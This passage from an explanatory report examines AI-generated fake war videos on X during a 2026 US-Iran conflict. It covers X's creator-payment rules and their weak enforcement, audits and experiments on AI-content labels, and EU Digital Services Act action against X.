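The fakes continued after Bier announced the rule. Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded with AI-generated content about the war" (Arab News, *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, 16 March 2026). He saw no sign that the rule had deterred creators, and pointed to a verified account whose AI-generated video of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike had more views than Bier's announcement.

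Bier asked another paid-subscription account to label its AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. The account ignored him, and the post stayed up and passed two million views. X didn't tell AFP how many accounts it had stopped paying.

In April, ISD reported that the networks it was studying had posted unlabeled AI-generated videos of captured American soldiers, crashing jets and damaged Israeli cities, and that these posts had received millions of views. ISD took this as evidence that X was enforcing the rule inconsistently.

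This evidence is discouraging but limited. Bodnar described what he saw less than two weeks after the announcement, before X had much time to punish anyone. ISD chose its networks because they were active and successful, so they don't show what happened to more cautious accounts. The war was also producing new events to fake every day, so the number of fakes could have stayed high even if the rule had prevented some.

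If Bier was right that 99% of the accounts spreading AI war videos were seeking payments, a well-enforced rule should have had a large effect. It apparently didn't, which suggests that X missed too many violations, that the penalty was too small, or that Bier overestimated the importance of money. Some accounts may also have wanted followers they could profit from later, and suspending payments would not stop them from gaining those followers.

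#### Later changes to X's payments

In July 2026, X announced that it would send the earnings from copied posts to the original uploader. *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент* ("X cracks down on creators who steal content"; Сизов, 2026) reports that this applies even if the copier adds a watermark or an introduction. Bier said X had identified 1.5 million copied posts in its latest payment cycle and would redirect more than $1 million.

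This could affect game clips more than the March rule did, because people usually copy them. But the rule may work badly if the gamer uploaded the original only to YouTube, because the first person on X to pass it off as war footage could look like its creator.

X went further in August, when it announced the end of Creator Revenue Sharing. Earnings under that programme stopped accruing on 7 September, and Original Content Rewards replaced it. According to Pavithran's *New rules revealed*, Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, said the old incentives had become "misaligned" because some people were reusing other people's content. The new programme still pays according to views, and applicants still need five million unpaid views in three months and at least 500 verified followers.

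A requirement for original work should count against a reposted Arma clip, but someone who generates a fake missile strike may be able to claim it as their own work. The March rule is meant to cover that case. Pavithran lists it among X's current restrictions but describes the 90-day penalty as a suspension from the old programme, so it is unclear how the rule works under the new one.

X has kept looking for ways to attract creators. *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) describes the new programme as an attempt to find people who publish high-quality content. By November, X was also offering invited users cash bonuses for posting videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). It remains unknown whether these changes have reduced false war footage.

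### Labels for AI-generated video

TikTok and YouTube require users to disclose realistic AI-generated or significantly altered content, and both label videos from their own AI tools. Meta adds an "AI info" label when users disclose AI use or when it detects technical signals of it in the file. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises these rules and the research on whether such labels work.

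Another audit, which LeeYouk cites, supports Indicator's finding that platforms miss much of what they are supposed to label. On Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, only 61% of test uploads with standard AI signals received a label. The auditors also collected expert-identified deepfakes on sensitive subjects, and only 33% of those had a label. The lower figure is probably a better guide to war fakes, because people who want to deceive are unlikely to disclose that they used AI.

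A label can make people less likely to believe a post without reducing how many people see it. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels saying that AI had made a post with labels warning that it might mislead people. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. The warnings did more to discourage sharing than the labels that mentioned only AI, which had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post.

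Platform labels mostly describe how a video was made, so "AI-generated" could apply equally to a harmless cartoon and a fake massacre. ISD found that one labeled AI-generated video of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv drew more than 11 million views. The view count doesn't show that the label failed to inform viewers, because some may have understood that the video was fake and watched it for entertainment.

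Labels on AI content could make other kinds of fakes more believable. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not test game footage, but an Arma clip, which needs no AI label, could benefit in the same way.

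LeeYouk tested a more detailed system, in which creators could explain how and why they had used AI and mark the parts of an image they had changed. Fifteen viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the explanations to judge the posts, but even when they thought well of a disclosure, they did not always trust what the image showed. The system might help an honest creator who edited a photograph, but a person passing off a fake attack would have no reason to use it.

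### Pressure from the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to public debate. This duty applies whether a misleading video came from an AI model, a game or an old news report.

On 10 October 2023, three days after Hamas attacked Israel, Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner responsible for the law, wrote to Musk about false information on X. He mentioned old pictures from other conflicts and video game footage presented as real military footage, and asked for a reply within 24 hours.

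The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, saying it would examine, among other things, how well Community Notes worked against manipulated information in the EU. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, but for other failings: a misleading verification system, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

The finding on verification matters for war fakes because anyone can buy a blue tick, and it can make a stranger look trustworthy. Blue ticks were still for sale after the fine. In February and March 2026, most of the accounts in ISD's two networks bought subscriptions that included a tick, and many then presented themselves as news organisations.
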